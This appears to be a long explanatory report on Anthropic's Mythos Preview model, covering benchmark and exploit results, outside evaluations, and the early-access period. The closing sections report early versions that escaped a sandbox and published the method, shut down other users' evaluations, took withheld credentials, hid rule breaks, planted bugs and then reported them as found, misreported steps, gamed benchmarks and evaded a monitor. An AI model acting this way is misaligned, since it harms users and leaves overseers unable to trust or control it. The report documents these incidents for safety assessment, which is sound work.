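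Mythos Preview beat the best competitor in 17 of the 18 published comparisons, by a median of 13.1 points, according to R&D World's *Benchmark Snapshot* (2026). On MMMLU, a test of academic knowledge in 14 languages, Mythos Preview scored 92.7 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored between 92.6 and 93.6 per cent.

Several of the tests have almost no room left to show a jump. The best models already score above 90 per cent on GPQA Diamond and MMMLU, and SWE-bench Verified is close to that point. OpenAI had already stopped using SWE-bench Verified over similar concerns about memorisation. On BrowseComp, where models search the web for obscure facts, Mythos Preview scored 86.9 per cent against 83.7 for Opus 4.6, and Anthropic considered the test nearly exhausted. The new model also used 4.9 times fewer tokens per task, an improvement the score doesn't measure. Some of the answers had leaked online,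 and the model got 24 per cent right even without web access.

Anthropic also no longer relies on its automated tests of AI research to rule out dangerous ability, because recent models match the best human performers on nearly all of them. One of the tasks is to make a demanding piece of low-level code run faster. Mythos Preview sped it up by a factor of 399, compared with 190 for Opus 4.6. But Opus 4.6 had reached 427 with an experimental harness, so better tools had improved the result more than the newer model did.

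### Cybersecurity

In the April card, Anthropic called Mythos Preview a step change in "vulnerability discovery and exploitation", and the evidence is much stronger for exploitation.

Anthropic's older cyber tests were too easy to show how capable Mythos Preview was. One of them, Cybench, is a set of 40 hacking puzzles from four competitions. Anthropic ran 35 of the puzzles ten times each, and the model solved all of them every time.

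CyberGym is closer to real work. The model has to reproduce 1,507 known vulnerabilities in open-source software, given a general description of each. With one attempt at each, Opus 4.6 already did fairly well, scoring 0.67. Mythos Preview scored 0.83, which cut the failure rate by about half.

The Firefox 147 test grew out of the work with Mozilla and measures the skill Opus 4.6 had lacked. Anthropic sorted the crashes Opus 4.6 had found into 50 groups and gave them to each model, with instructions to start from a particular group. It ran five trials per group, for a total of 250. A model earned half a mark for partial control of the program and a full mark for running its own code, which it had to prove by reading a secret and copying it to another directory.

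Anthropic published the scores only as a chart. An online summary of the card, *Overview*, gives Mythos Preview a success rate of 84 per cent, with full code execution in 72.4 per cent of trials, against 15.2 per cent for Opus 4.6. Anthropic ran the test again in May for the Opus 4.8 system card, as it explained in a footnote. In that run, Mythos Preview wrote a full exploit in 70.8 per cent of trials and gained at least partial control in 86.8 per cent. Opus 4.8, a later model than Mythos Preview, wrote a full exploit in only 8.8 per cent.

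In this test, the models attacked Firefox's JavaScript engine on its own, without the browser's sandbox and other defences, so a full score does not mean that the model could break into a computer through a normal copy of Firefox. Almost every successful run also used the same two bugs, whichever group of crashes the model started from, so the 250 trials are less varied than they sound.

Anthropic therefore ran a variant of the test without those two bugs, and Mythos Preview still did better than the older models. (Wikipedia describes the variant differently, but the card is the original source.) Oddly, Sonnet 4.6 improved without the two bugs. Based on a few transcripts, Anthropic guesses that it had recognised them as promising and wasted its effort on exploits it could not finish. Across both versions of the test, Mythos Preview turned four different bugs into working exploits, while Opus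 4.6 did so with only one, and unreliably.

In the Project Glasswing announcement, Anthropic also described attacks on real, up-to-date software. It reported that Mythos Preview had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting. The model also combined several vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core of the system that runs most servers, to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control. These cases are good evidence of a new kind of ability, but Anthropic picked them because they succeeded, so they don't show how often the model fails.

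Six weeks later, Anthropic had better measurements. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explained in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that no public exploit benchmark had been hard enough for Mythos Preview in April. They reported results on two new academic benchmarks and an updated Anthropic benchmark.

ExploitBench, by Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley, uses 41 patched vulnerabilities in V8, the JavaScript engine in the Chrome browser. A model gets a vulnerable version and the patch that fixes it, and has to write an exploit. Software checks its progress through 16 stages. V8's internal sandbox stays on, which makes this test harder and more realistic than the Firefox one. Full success still gives an attacker control of only one browser tab. Mythos Preview ran its own code with 21 of the 41 vulnerabilities. No other model did so with any of them using the same harness, and a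 single competitor did so with two using proprietary tools. Anthropic ran the Claude models itself, but the benchmark's makers checked the results and transcripts. Lee wrote that Mythos Preview once carried out a plan that Lee and another expert had discussed and dismissed as too complex.

ExploitGym is broader, with 898 patched vulnerabilities in V8, the Linux kernel and other open-source projects. With two hours per task and some defences switched off, Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw in 157 cases and Opus 4.6 in 15. The totals were 226 and 36 when attacks through other flaws were included. Mythos Preview still failed on most of the tasks, and one other model could also frequently write kernel exploits.

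Anthropic's own benchmark, SCONE-bench, gives the weakest support for a sudden jump. It measures how much simulated money a model can steal from smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move cryptocurrency. Mythos Preview took $35 million, about $15 million more than any other model tested, but the test had only 12 contracts, so a few valuable ones could decide the total. Cheng and colleagues also found that the total had doubled steadily, about every 0.7 months, across Anthropic's models since Opus 4.5, so on this measure Mythos Preview continued a very fast rise that had begun before it.

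### Where Mythos Preview fell short

In everyday use, Anthropic's staff saw mistakes that would embarrass a careful junior colleague. One employee asked the model for a tutorial on speeding up programs for a type of chip and caught four factual errors. When asked to "triple-check" the work, the model found four more bugs, including a function it had invented. In another session, it gave two confident, contradictory answers about how Anthropic's own API worked, and both included errors. A single test call would have settled the question, but the model made one only when the user asked.

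In another example, Mythos Preview optimised a piece of code and then ran about 160 more experiments, most of them with names such as "grind" and "finalgrind". It was rerunning the same code until random variation produced a better time, and it recorded one such outlier as a new best. It also found two new ways to cheat on the AI research tasks, by moving work outside the timed part of the program and by training a forecasting model on the answers. Anthropic excluded those trials from its results.

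In the first weeks of internal use, some people claimed that Mythos Preview had independently made a major contribution to Anthropic's research. The company followed up on each claim and found that the contribution was real but smaller than it first seemed or of a different kind. Sometimes the model had reliably carried out a plan that a person had specified. Anthropic acknowledged that reviewing only positive claims could have biased its findings.

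In a survey, Anthropic staff estimated that the model made them, on average, about four times as productive as they would be without AI. Anthropic calculated that this would speed up its overall progress by less than two times, because new ideas also need computing power for large experiments. In a smaller survey, only one of 18 people thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. The model did best on long programming jobs with a clear goal and a way to check the result. In live operations it often confused correlation with causation, and Anthropic did not think it was safe to leave the model unsupervised in a production system.

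### What a developer's own tests can settle

Comparisons between Anthropic's own models are the best of this evidence, because the company had full access to both models and could run them on the same tests with the same tools. Outsiders could also test Opus 4.6 themselves and check its scores on public benchmarks.

Comparisons with rivals are weaker because Anthropic took most of its competitors' figures from their own reports or public leaderboards, where the tools and settings may have differed. On Terminal-Bench, Anthropic could no longer reproduce the earlier scores of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, so it left the model out of the longer version of the test. Outsiders can't see most of the benchmarks in the AECI or judge whether Anthropic's collection favours the skills its models are good at.

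Anthropic made mistakes in its own tests. It had marked some correct Cybench answers as wrong, and it had run some AI research tasks with less working memory than the models could use. In June Anthropic reported that its test of how far a model can speed up AI training had given different results on different processors. A new run on fixed hardware raised the published result of Mythos Preview by 43 per cent and that of Opus 4.6 by only 2 per cent, so the original test had understated the new model's lead. This counts against the suspicion that Anthropic's mistakes always made the model look better.

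The company also left out MMMU-Pro, a test with images, because it had found many of the images in its training data and could not estimate the effect on the score. Disclosing this makes the other scores easier to believe, but Anthropic chose the tests, and almost none of them include active defenders. Outside bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute and Epoch AI are better placed to assess attacks on whole networks and to rank the model against rivals.

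### Later models

The spokesperson's description of Mythos as "the most capable we've built to date" remained true for about eleven weeks. On 16 April, Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026) reported that the company had conceded Opus 4.7 was less capable than Mythos. Opus 4.8, released on 28 May, scored 155.5 on the AECI, compared with 158.3 for Mythos Preview on the same set of tests.

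On 9 June Anthropic announced Mythos 5 and called it "the most capable model we have ever trained". Its AECI was 161.29, against 158.91 for Mythos Preview, but the error ranges overlap, so the index alone is weak evidence of an improvement. The exploit tests are stronger evidence. Mythos 5 wrote a full exploit in 88.4 per cent of the Firefox trials, against 70.8 per cent for Mythos Preview, and completed an average of 10.75 of the 16 stages in ExploitBench, against 9.90. The two models scored almost the same on CyberGym.

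Customers could buy Claude Fable 5, a version of the same model with safeguards that blocked hacking. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) gives Fable 5's score on SWE-bench Pro as 80.3 per cent, compared with 77.8 per cent for Mythos Preview. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1, the successor to Mythos 5, matched or exceeded it across the company's internal cybersecurity tests.

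In July the cheaper Opus line reached Mythos Preview's general ability with Opus 5, which had an AECI of 162.1. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Claude Opus 5* (2026) that this was the first Opus model on the higher trend line that Mythos Preview had started.

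## What outside testers found

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, has measured the hacking ability of AI models since 2023. It runs the same tests on models from different companies, and it had access to Mythos Preview before the launch.

### Attacks on simulated networks

AISI's simpler tests are capture-the-flag tasks, a format borrowed from hacking competitions. The tester hides a piece of text, the flag, in a deliberately flawed system, and the model has to find and exploit the flaw to retrieve it. Retrieving the flag proves success, so nobody has to judge the quality of the attempt. AISI grades the tasks at four levels of difficulty. A data analyst with no security training might manage the lowest, while the highest, expert, usually requires ten or more years of experience. Before April 2025 no model could complete an expert task. Mythos Preview succeeded 73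 per cent of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. There may be few expert tasks, however, since a 70-task version of the collection, which AISI later used to compare models over time, contains only eight.

Each of these tasks tests a single skill, but an intruder in a company's network has to string together dozens of steps on many machines. AISI therefore built "The Last Ones", a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines. The attack takes 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps across all ten attempts, compared with 16 for the next best model, Opus 4.6.

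Ten attempts are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. Mythos Preview succeeded three times, which gives a usual 95 per cent interval of roughly 7 to 65 per cent. If its true rate were only 7 per cent, it would still succeed three or more times in about one of every 40 sets of ten attempts. If the true rate were 65 per cent, three or fewer successes would be about equally rare. Opus 4.6 finished none of its ten attempts, which is compatible with a true rate as high as 31 per cent, so the completions alone don't prove that Mythos Preview was better. The average number of steps is stronger evidence because it includes the failed attempts.

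The simulated network was also an easier target than many real ones. It had no active defenders, none of the usual defensive software and no penalty for setting off alarms. The model started with access to the network and instructions to attack it. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended business networks by itself, but said it couldn't be sure how the model would do against well-defended ones. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* reported this as a finding that the model couldn't reliably attack hardened networks, but AISI hadn't tested it on any.

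Mythos Preview failed to complete AISI's other simulated network, "Cooling Tower", which includes industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part, so the failure is weak evidence of how well it handles industrial systems. Its scores on the simulated networks were still rising when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens, and AISI expected it to do better with more tokens.

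### The early and April versions

AISI ran those first tests on an early version of Mythos Preview. It then received a newer checkpoint, a copy of the model from later in its development, and in May published better results in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* By then it had also tested GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April. The intervals in the table depend on the number of attempts.

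| Model | Finished "The Last Ones" | 95% interval for the success rate | Finished "Cooling Tower" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0–31% | 0 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, early version | 3 of 10 | 7–65% | Never |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 7–65% | 0 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, April version | 6 of 10 | 26–88% | 3 of 10 |

The two versions caused much confusion. Sceptics pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of tests and had launched without catastrophe. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), an 11 June review of the public evidence, explains part of the disagreement. Anthropic gave its Project Glasswing partners the stronger April version, but some testers had published scores for the early one. That version was very close to GPT-5.5 in hacking ability, so people who saw little difference between the two companies' models were often right about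 the version they were discussing.

AISI's results on "The Last Ones" don't separate the April version from GPT-5.5 very firmly either. If the two models were equally good, chance would give Mythos Preview a lead of three or more completions about one time in eight. The three completions of "Cooling Tower", where GPT-5.5 had none, make chance a less likely explanation.

### Tests that ran out of hard tasks

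AISI also estimates each model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete, measured by how long a human expert would take. For example, AISI estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, would succeed 80 per cent of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. In February AISI calculated that time horizons had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were both well above that trend.

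It is hard to know how far the results were above the earlier trend, because only six of AISI's tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and on the sixth once AISI removed the token limit. The tasks were too easy to separate the two models. AISI did not know whether the results were a one-off break from the trend or the start of a faster one.

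METR, a non-profit research group that measures time horizons mainly on software tasks, had the same trouble. It times skilled people on each task, runs the model on the task six times, and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time. The headline figure is the task length at which that chance falls to 50 per cent. On 8 May METR added the early version of Mythos Preview to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* explains that only 5 of the 228 tasks were that long. Mythos Preview was the first model to reach that range, and METR gave no precise estimate for it. METR had not measured GPT-5.5, so its work could not settle the comparison with OpenAI.

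METR's results suggest that the early version did not depart much from the trend in general software work. AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's data without Mythos Preview, and 4 months with it. One model can't change a trend much, especially when the test is too easy for it, but the small change fits Anthropic's finding that the big improvement was in writing exploits.

### Epoch AI's review

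Because hard tests were scarce, Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one score, the "Cyber-ECI". This is a modified version of Epoch's capabilities index, which Anthropic had also adapted, restricted to cybersecurity. On the Cyber-ECI, the April version of Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90 per cent interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

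The intervals overlap, but Epoch AI still judged Mythos Preview much better than GPT-5.5 at developing exploits. Much of Mythos Preview's lead over the trend came from ExploitBench, ExploitGym, AISI's simulated networks and Anthropic's smart-contract test. On several of the older tests, models were already scoring close to the maximum possible. In CyberGym, for example, some vulnerability descriptions are too vague to identify the right flaw, so even a perfect model could not score 100 per cent. A comparison of the two models on such tests could easily have missed a large difference.

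Irregular's CyScenarioBench, on which GPT-5.3-Codex had failed completely in February, was still hard enough to be informative. Mythos Preview finished 29.2 per cent of its runs, and the later Opus 4.8 finished 16.6 per cent. Both figures come from Anthropic's launch post for Mythos 5, though Epoch AI checked with Irregular that results from different companies were comparable. Epoch AI chose the tests and did the analysis, but its review is only partly independent because it took many of the scores from AI companies' own publications.

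The review's most useful distinction is between finding a vulnerability and exploiting it. Nearly all the benchmarks measure exploitation, and Epoch AI thought the improvement there was clear. It knew of no public benchmark still hard enough to test how well models find flaws in source code. Project Glasswing's partners had reported many new flaws since April, but they had also received up to $100 million in credits to search for them. An older model with the same budget might have found many of them too.

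The curl project allowed a more direct comparison because earlier AI tools had already searched its heavily checked data-transfer software. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability there and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding problems than the earlier tools. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws and that Mythos Preview's advantage probably lay in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws were serious. A model that can write an exploit can check whether a suspected flaw is real, which saves people a lot of work. Four of the five curl reports were wrong, which fits poorly with that argument, although Epoch AI notes that curl's maintainers also thought there were few false positives.

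### AISLE's test of small models

The security company AISLE made the best-known case against treating Mythos Preview as exceptional. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, its founder, Fort, tested whether small, cheap models could recognise the flaws that Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview's abilities. Most of the models tested were open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them without the developer's supervision.

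Fort gave eight models only the function containing a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, with some explanation of where the function's data came from. All eight found the flaw. The smallest used 3.6 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) at any one time and cost $0.11 per million tokens. The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw was harder. One small model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120b, worked out the whole problem, some others worked out part of it, and Alibaba's Qwen3 32B labeled the code safe.

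Two days after Anthropic's announcement, Fort added a test that badly weakened the first result. A reader, Chase Brower, had found that GPT-OSS-20b, the smallest of the eight, still reported a vulnerability in the repaired FreeBSD function. Fort gave the repaired version to seven of the models, six of them three times each, and only GPT-OSS-120b correctly labeled it safe every time. Three of the models were wrong on all three runs. A program that labeled all code vulnerable would also have scored eight out of eight on the original test. If a model wrongly flagged half of a project's 10,000 sound functions, the maintainers would have to check 5,000 false alarms.

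*Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, replies that AISLE had told the small models where to look and given them hints about what to look for. Real software may have hundreds of thousands of files, and much of the difficulty is deciding which few lines to examine. Fort had conceded this in the original article. The small models had no tools and could not run code, and Fort called their performance an upper limit on what they would do in an unaided search. But Fort also argued that a well-designed system narrows the search before querying a model, and can run cheap models over everything instead of relying on one expensive model to look in the right place.

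In the comments on LessWrong, where the essay also appeared, Fort accused its author of confusing "toy experiments" with what AISLE's full product could do. Fort's follow-up, *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, gives the example of an April release of OpenSSL, the software that encrypts much of the web's traffic. AISLE received credit for five vulnerabilities and Anthropic for one, which AISLE had already reported. This is better evidence than the eight-model test because the flaws were new and nobody had pointed to them, though AISLE sells a competing product and chose the comparison. Its record shows that specialists can find serious flaws with widely available models, but not that a small model could do so without the specialists' system.

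Fort and Epoch AI agreed that earlier models were already good at finding flaws and thought the new model stood out more in exploiting them. Fort thought the small models reasoned well about whether a flaw was dangerous, but none of them devised the step that had made Mythos Preview's FreeBSD attack work, and Fort didn't test whether their alternatives would work. Fort said that inventing such steps was where Mythos-class capability "genuinely separates".

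### How far ahead the model was in March

The leaked draft called Mythos "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities". Later scores on Epoch AI's cyber index allow a rough check. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, for 23 October, give these figures and warn that some of them rest on only a few tests:

| Model | Developer | Cyber index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 157 |
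| GLM-5.3 (open-weight) | Z.ai | 160 |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 162 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 165 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 171 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 171 |

GPT-5.4 came out in March, so Mythos Preview was about 8 points ahead of a leading public rival at the time of the leak. By comparison, the top score rose by only 6 points between April and October. AISI's first tests also put Mythos Preview ahead, since no other model had finished "The Last Ones" or come within five steps of its average. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, counts the results of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 among the largest jumps the institute had observed.

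"Far ahead" was therefore a fair description of the model's skill at exploiting flaws, compared with models other companies had released. It was more doubtful as a claim about cyber capabilities in general, because nobody has shown a comparable lead in finding flaws. Anthropic also wrote the draft around mid-March, when it may have had only the early version, and a model close to GPT-5.5 would have had a smaller lead over GPT-5.4.

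Anthropic could not know how Mythos compared with "any other AI model." OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April and was probably already testing it in March, when Anthropic could not examine it, though it was the most relevant competitor. By the end of April, Mythos's lead on Epoch AI's index was down to 3 points.

### The wave of similar models

The draft also predicted "an upcoming wave of models" whose attacks would far outpace defenders, but it gave no date. On 2 June, Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it expected "many other AI companies" to have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027. It warned that these companies could release the models without safeguards against misuse.

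AISI's measurements in July 2026 put the best open-weight model it had tested, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), well short of Mythos Preview. They did not support Uren's (2026) claim, made on 26 June in a security newsletter on the website Lawfare, that open-weight models had closed the gap and made the debate about Mythos "moot". GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6 on capture-the-flag tasks and got about as far as the older Opus 4.5 on "The Last Ones". Leading closed models had reached its level four to seven months earlier, a smaller gap than the six to ten months seen through most of 2025. A full attempt at one of AISI's simulated networks cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with roughly $85 with Opus 4.6.

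Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in August. According to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026), the company reported that the model beat Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, though it did worse than Western models on other security and coding tests. The CyberGym result isn't very informative. Epoch AI suspected in June that the test was essentially exhausted, and Fable 5's safeguards block hacking, which may have lowered its score.

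Anthropic took GLM-5.3 as proof that its forecast had come true early. On 29 September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models as capable as Mythos Preview "have now arrived", and that Z.ai had released this one without meaningful safeguards. They also cited an assessment by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation that found GLM-5.3 to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model. That finding is weaker than the claim that GLM-5.3 matches Mythos Preview, because it ranks the model only among those that anyone can download. Anthropic had justified its own restricted release by predicting that such models would arrive, so it had an interest in showing that the prediction was right.

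Other tests put GLM-5.3 close behind Mythos Preview. Barry's October comparison for Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, ranked GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model, with a score of 160, 5 points below Mythos Preview's. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of Irregular's 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once. This was Irregular's best recorded result for an openly available model, but counting a scenario as completed after one success is a lenient standard, and the model still trailed the leaders.

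Barry's six to seven months and AISI's July figure measure different things, so comparing them doesn't show that the gap stopped shrinking. AISI compared release dates, while Epoch AI counted back from October, two months after GLM-5.3 came out. Counted from its August launch, GLM-5.3 was roughly four or five months behind closed models of similar ability, near the lower end of AISI's range.

GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, could also build working exploits, the ability that had made Mythos Preview stand out in the spring. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* for 11 November that it built them for six versions of Firefox in a controlled test, at about $1,000 each. The tests differed, but Opus 4.6 had largely failed at this work in March, even with some of the browser's defences switched off.

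The first half of the draft's prediction has largely come true. By October GPT-6 Astra was well above Mythos Preview on the cyber index, and an openly available model was only a few points below it. Anthropic made a more specific, dated forecast that "many" companies would have models at or above Mythos Preview's level. On the October scores, OpenAI was the only other company that clearly qualified, but the forecast runs until June 2027. Open-weight models have also continued to improve. On 3 December, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the best of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind the closed frontier. That figure is for general ability, and the lag in hacking may be longer or shorter.

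The second half of the prediction, that attacks would far outpace defenders, is much harder to test. AISI's simulated networks have no defenders, and benchmark scores don't measure how quickly real companies repair their software. The AI researcher and writer Nathan Lambert argued in the autumn that GLM-5.3 had crossed the Mythos threshold "by all measures" and that little had changed in the month or so after its release. GLM-5.3 had not quite crossed that threshold on Epoch AI's index, but the gap was small enough that his argument is still somewhat persuasive. Lambert concluded that even if Mythos had been released with open weights in April, there would have been more attacks but no disaster.

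Soon afterwards, there was a burst of critical vulnerability disclosures that people called "Black October", along with a rise in reported hacks. On 30 October, Lambert (2026) largely stood by the earlier view in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* but admitted to being nervous about it. The disclosures are ambiguous evidence because each was a flaw that somebody found and reported, and defenders were using the same kinds of models to look for flaws.

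## Who had early access, and what happened while they tested

Anthropic confirmed on 26 March that a few customers were testing its new model. The company revealed in the system card on 7 April that its own staff had already been using the model for a month by then. More details of the trial period are in the Project Glasswing announcement and Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which assesses whether the model might do serious harm on its own initiative. Anthropic has never named the March customers, so part of this timeline is inferred.

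| Date in 2026 | What Anthropic disclosed | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| By 24 February | It held a 24-hour review, its first before wide internal use | When the review began |
| 24 February | Staff got an early version; a new safety policy took effect and the first Risk Report came out | Which of these happened first |
| Between 24 February and 26 March | A small set of outside customers got the model | Their names, start dates and terms |
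| 26 March | The spokesperson confirmed the customer trial | Which version the customers had |
| 7 April | Project Glasswing began, and many partners had already used the model "for several weeks" | Whether those partners were the March customers |

### The 24-hour review

With earlier models, Anthropic let its staff use a new version in tools such as Claude Code as soon as the tests run during training looked acceptable. In those tools, a model can edit files and run commands with little supervision. Mythos improved so much during training that the company worried it could damage Anthropic's own systems if it were misaligned, meaning that it acted against its developers' intentions. For the first time, Anthropic kept a new version out of those tools for 24 hours while staff examined it.

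Only a small group could use the model that day. Specialists in alignment, security and the inner workings of models ran about a dozen quick checks in parallel. An automated auditor held conversations with the model designed to provoke bad behaviour, and the team repeated these conversations while suppressing the model's awareness that it might be in a test. They also checked whether it was hiding its abilities, replayed a week of real requests from Anthropic's programmers, and tried to get it to steal secret keys or its own weights, the numbers that make up the model.

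The model refused to help with the thefts, even under pressure. The team found no evidence of consistent hidden goals, but did find that the model sometimes reported steps it had not carried out, or knowingly submitted wrong proofs to hard mathematical problems. It was also better than its predecessor at completing a secret side task without a monitoring program detecting it. Research leaders reviewed the findings and approved internal use.

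The review missed the worst behaviour, which appeared only once staff were using the model for real work. Anthropic said that the auditor could not convincingly imitate the very long working sessions in which the trouble occurred, and that the incidents were too rare to show up in a small sample. It also said that the small test group had limited the variety of tasks, and that the one-day deadline had encouraged people to look for blatant failures. The review was still a real precaution, and *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the American security think tank IST, called it an important and overlooked detail. But passing it gave little indication of how the model would behave in the kind of use that Anthropic then allowed.

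Anthropic has kept the practice. It first gave a later internal model a limited deployment in better-controlled settings, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's August report. The formal review was still short and consisted mainly of discussions among key staff.

### The first outside users

The *Alignment Risk Update* gives the order of events but no dates. Anthropic deployed the model internally, then released it to "a small set of external customers" through a limited research programme. In the system card, the company refers to "external pilot users", and on 26 March the spokesperson mentioned "early access customers". The three terms probably refer to the same group or to largely overlapping groups.

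In the Project Glasswing announcement of 7 April, Anthropic wrote that many partners had already had the model for "several weeks". If that means at least three, they had it by 17 March, nine days before the leak and at about the time somebody at Anthropic was writing the launch post. The obvious candidates for the March customers are the eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. It is a fair guess that any particular one was among them, but not certain, because Anthropic did not say that all partners had the model that early. Some gave testimonials for the announcement, so at least those had tried the model before 7 April. Anthropic had also given access to more than 40 other organisations without saying when, and a company might have tested Mythos in March and never joined the programme.

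METR, Epoch AI, AISI and other bodies that Anthropic did not name tested the model before release as outside evaluators, not as customers. One of them gave an early version an unpublished machine-learning problem whose solution depended on five key insights. The model rediscovered four of the insights, and Opus 4.6 rediscovered two. The evaluators estimated that an experienced engineer would need several days to a week to find and implement those four. They also saw the model judge ideas poorly, test its hypotheses too little and draw overconfident conclusions.

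The pilot users did not report any serious alignment-related incidents. This is mildly reassuring at best, because the behaviour that worried Anthropic was rare. The company's staff saw earlier versions break a rule and then try to hide it in fewer than one in 100,000 interactions. At a rate of one in 100,000, a pilot with 10,000 interactions would have had about a 10 per cent chance of including even one case, and the customer would still have had to notice it.

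### What the earlier versions did

Anthropic counted "a few dozen significant incidents" in its internal use of the model. In most of them, the model took drastic or forbidden measures to get past an obstacle in a difficult task, a pattern the company called reckless.

The best-known case was a test in which a simulated user told an early version of the model to break out of a sandbox (a sealed-off computer) and message the researcher in charge. It succeeded, and the researcher found out from an unexpected email. Without being asked, the model also posted details of its method on several obscure but public websites. It did not reach its own weights or Anthropic's internal systems, so this was not a full escape from the company's control. In a harder test by an outside evaluator, an early version failed to find any new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox.

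Other incidents happened in ordinary work. When a researcher asked the model to stop one evaluation, it shut down similar evaluations for every user, despite specific warnings to be careful. In another session it posted a colleague's technical material on a public web page against that person's wishes. In several cases it obtained passwords or other credentials that Anthropic had deliberately withheld. In the rare cases of concealment, measurements of the model's internal activity showed patterns associated with deception and avoiding suspicion, even where its written reasoning was ambiguous.

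Anthropic wanted partners to use the model to look for vulnerabilities. When earlier versions did this work, they occasionally inserted a flaw into the code and then reported it as if it had been there all along. This happened only in a sandbox, and Anthropic never saw the model try it on real software. Still, anyone using such a version to search for bugs would have had to check each finding against the original code.

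Anthropic was fairly confident that the model was trying to finish its tasks by unacceptable means and had no hidden aim of its own. It admitted that it had not been "aware of the level of risk" when it first deployed the early versions internally. Its monitoring during training had shown some loosely similar behaviour, but nobody knew how that would carry over to real use.

Anthropic shared some of these earlier versions with the external pilot users. Its admission covers only the first internal deployment, and the company gave no dates for the incidents, so it is unclear how much it knew about the problem when it gave customers the model, or what it told them.

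It said that all the severe incidents involved versions that predated some of the most effective training changes, and that the final model was "greatly improved". It reported no clear cover-ups by the final version, but said the tendencies did "not appear to be completely absent" and that the model still took reckless shortcuts when less was at stake. It urged outside users not to put the model where a rash action could do hard-to-reverse damage.

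Anthropic called Mythos Preview its best-aligned model but probably also the one that posed the greatest alignment risk. The company compared it to an expert mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but takes clients to more dangerous places. Similarly, people gave the more reliable model harder work and watched it less. Anthropic rated the overall risk of serious harm from misalignment as "very low, but higher than for previous models". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company raised its general estimate to "low" in August, citing recent cybersecurity incidents. According to Mowshowitz, it also retroactively changed its February rating to "low".

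### The terms of access

The terms that Anthropic published in April had three main parts. Partners could use the model only for defensive cybersecurity, Anthropic vetted them before giving them access, and classifiers watched what they did with it. A classifier is a separate program that flags dangerous requests. These ones used probes, as the monitoring of Opus 4.6 had done, and sorted suspicious use into three categories:

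| Category | Example | Mythos Preview | Plan for general-release models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing a computer worm | Monitor | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Developing an exploit | Monitor | Block in many or most cases |
| Dual use | Looking for vulnerabilities | Monitor | No blocking plan stated |

Anthropic chose not to block anything in these hacking categories because defenders sometimes need to write exploits too. It still ran real-time classifiers against help with biological and chemical weapons.

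This arrangement relied mainly on choosing trustworthy partners. The model's training gave some further protection: in Anthropic's tests, the model complied with attempted misuse less than half as often as Opus 4.6. But if someone with legitimate access got past that training, the classifiers would have alerted Anthropic to an attack without blocking it.

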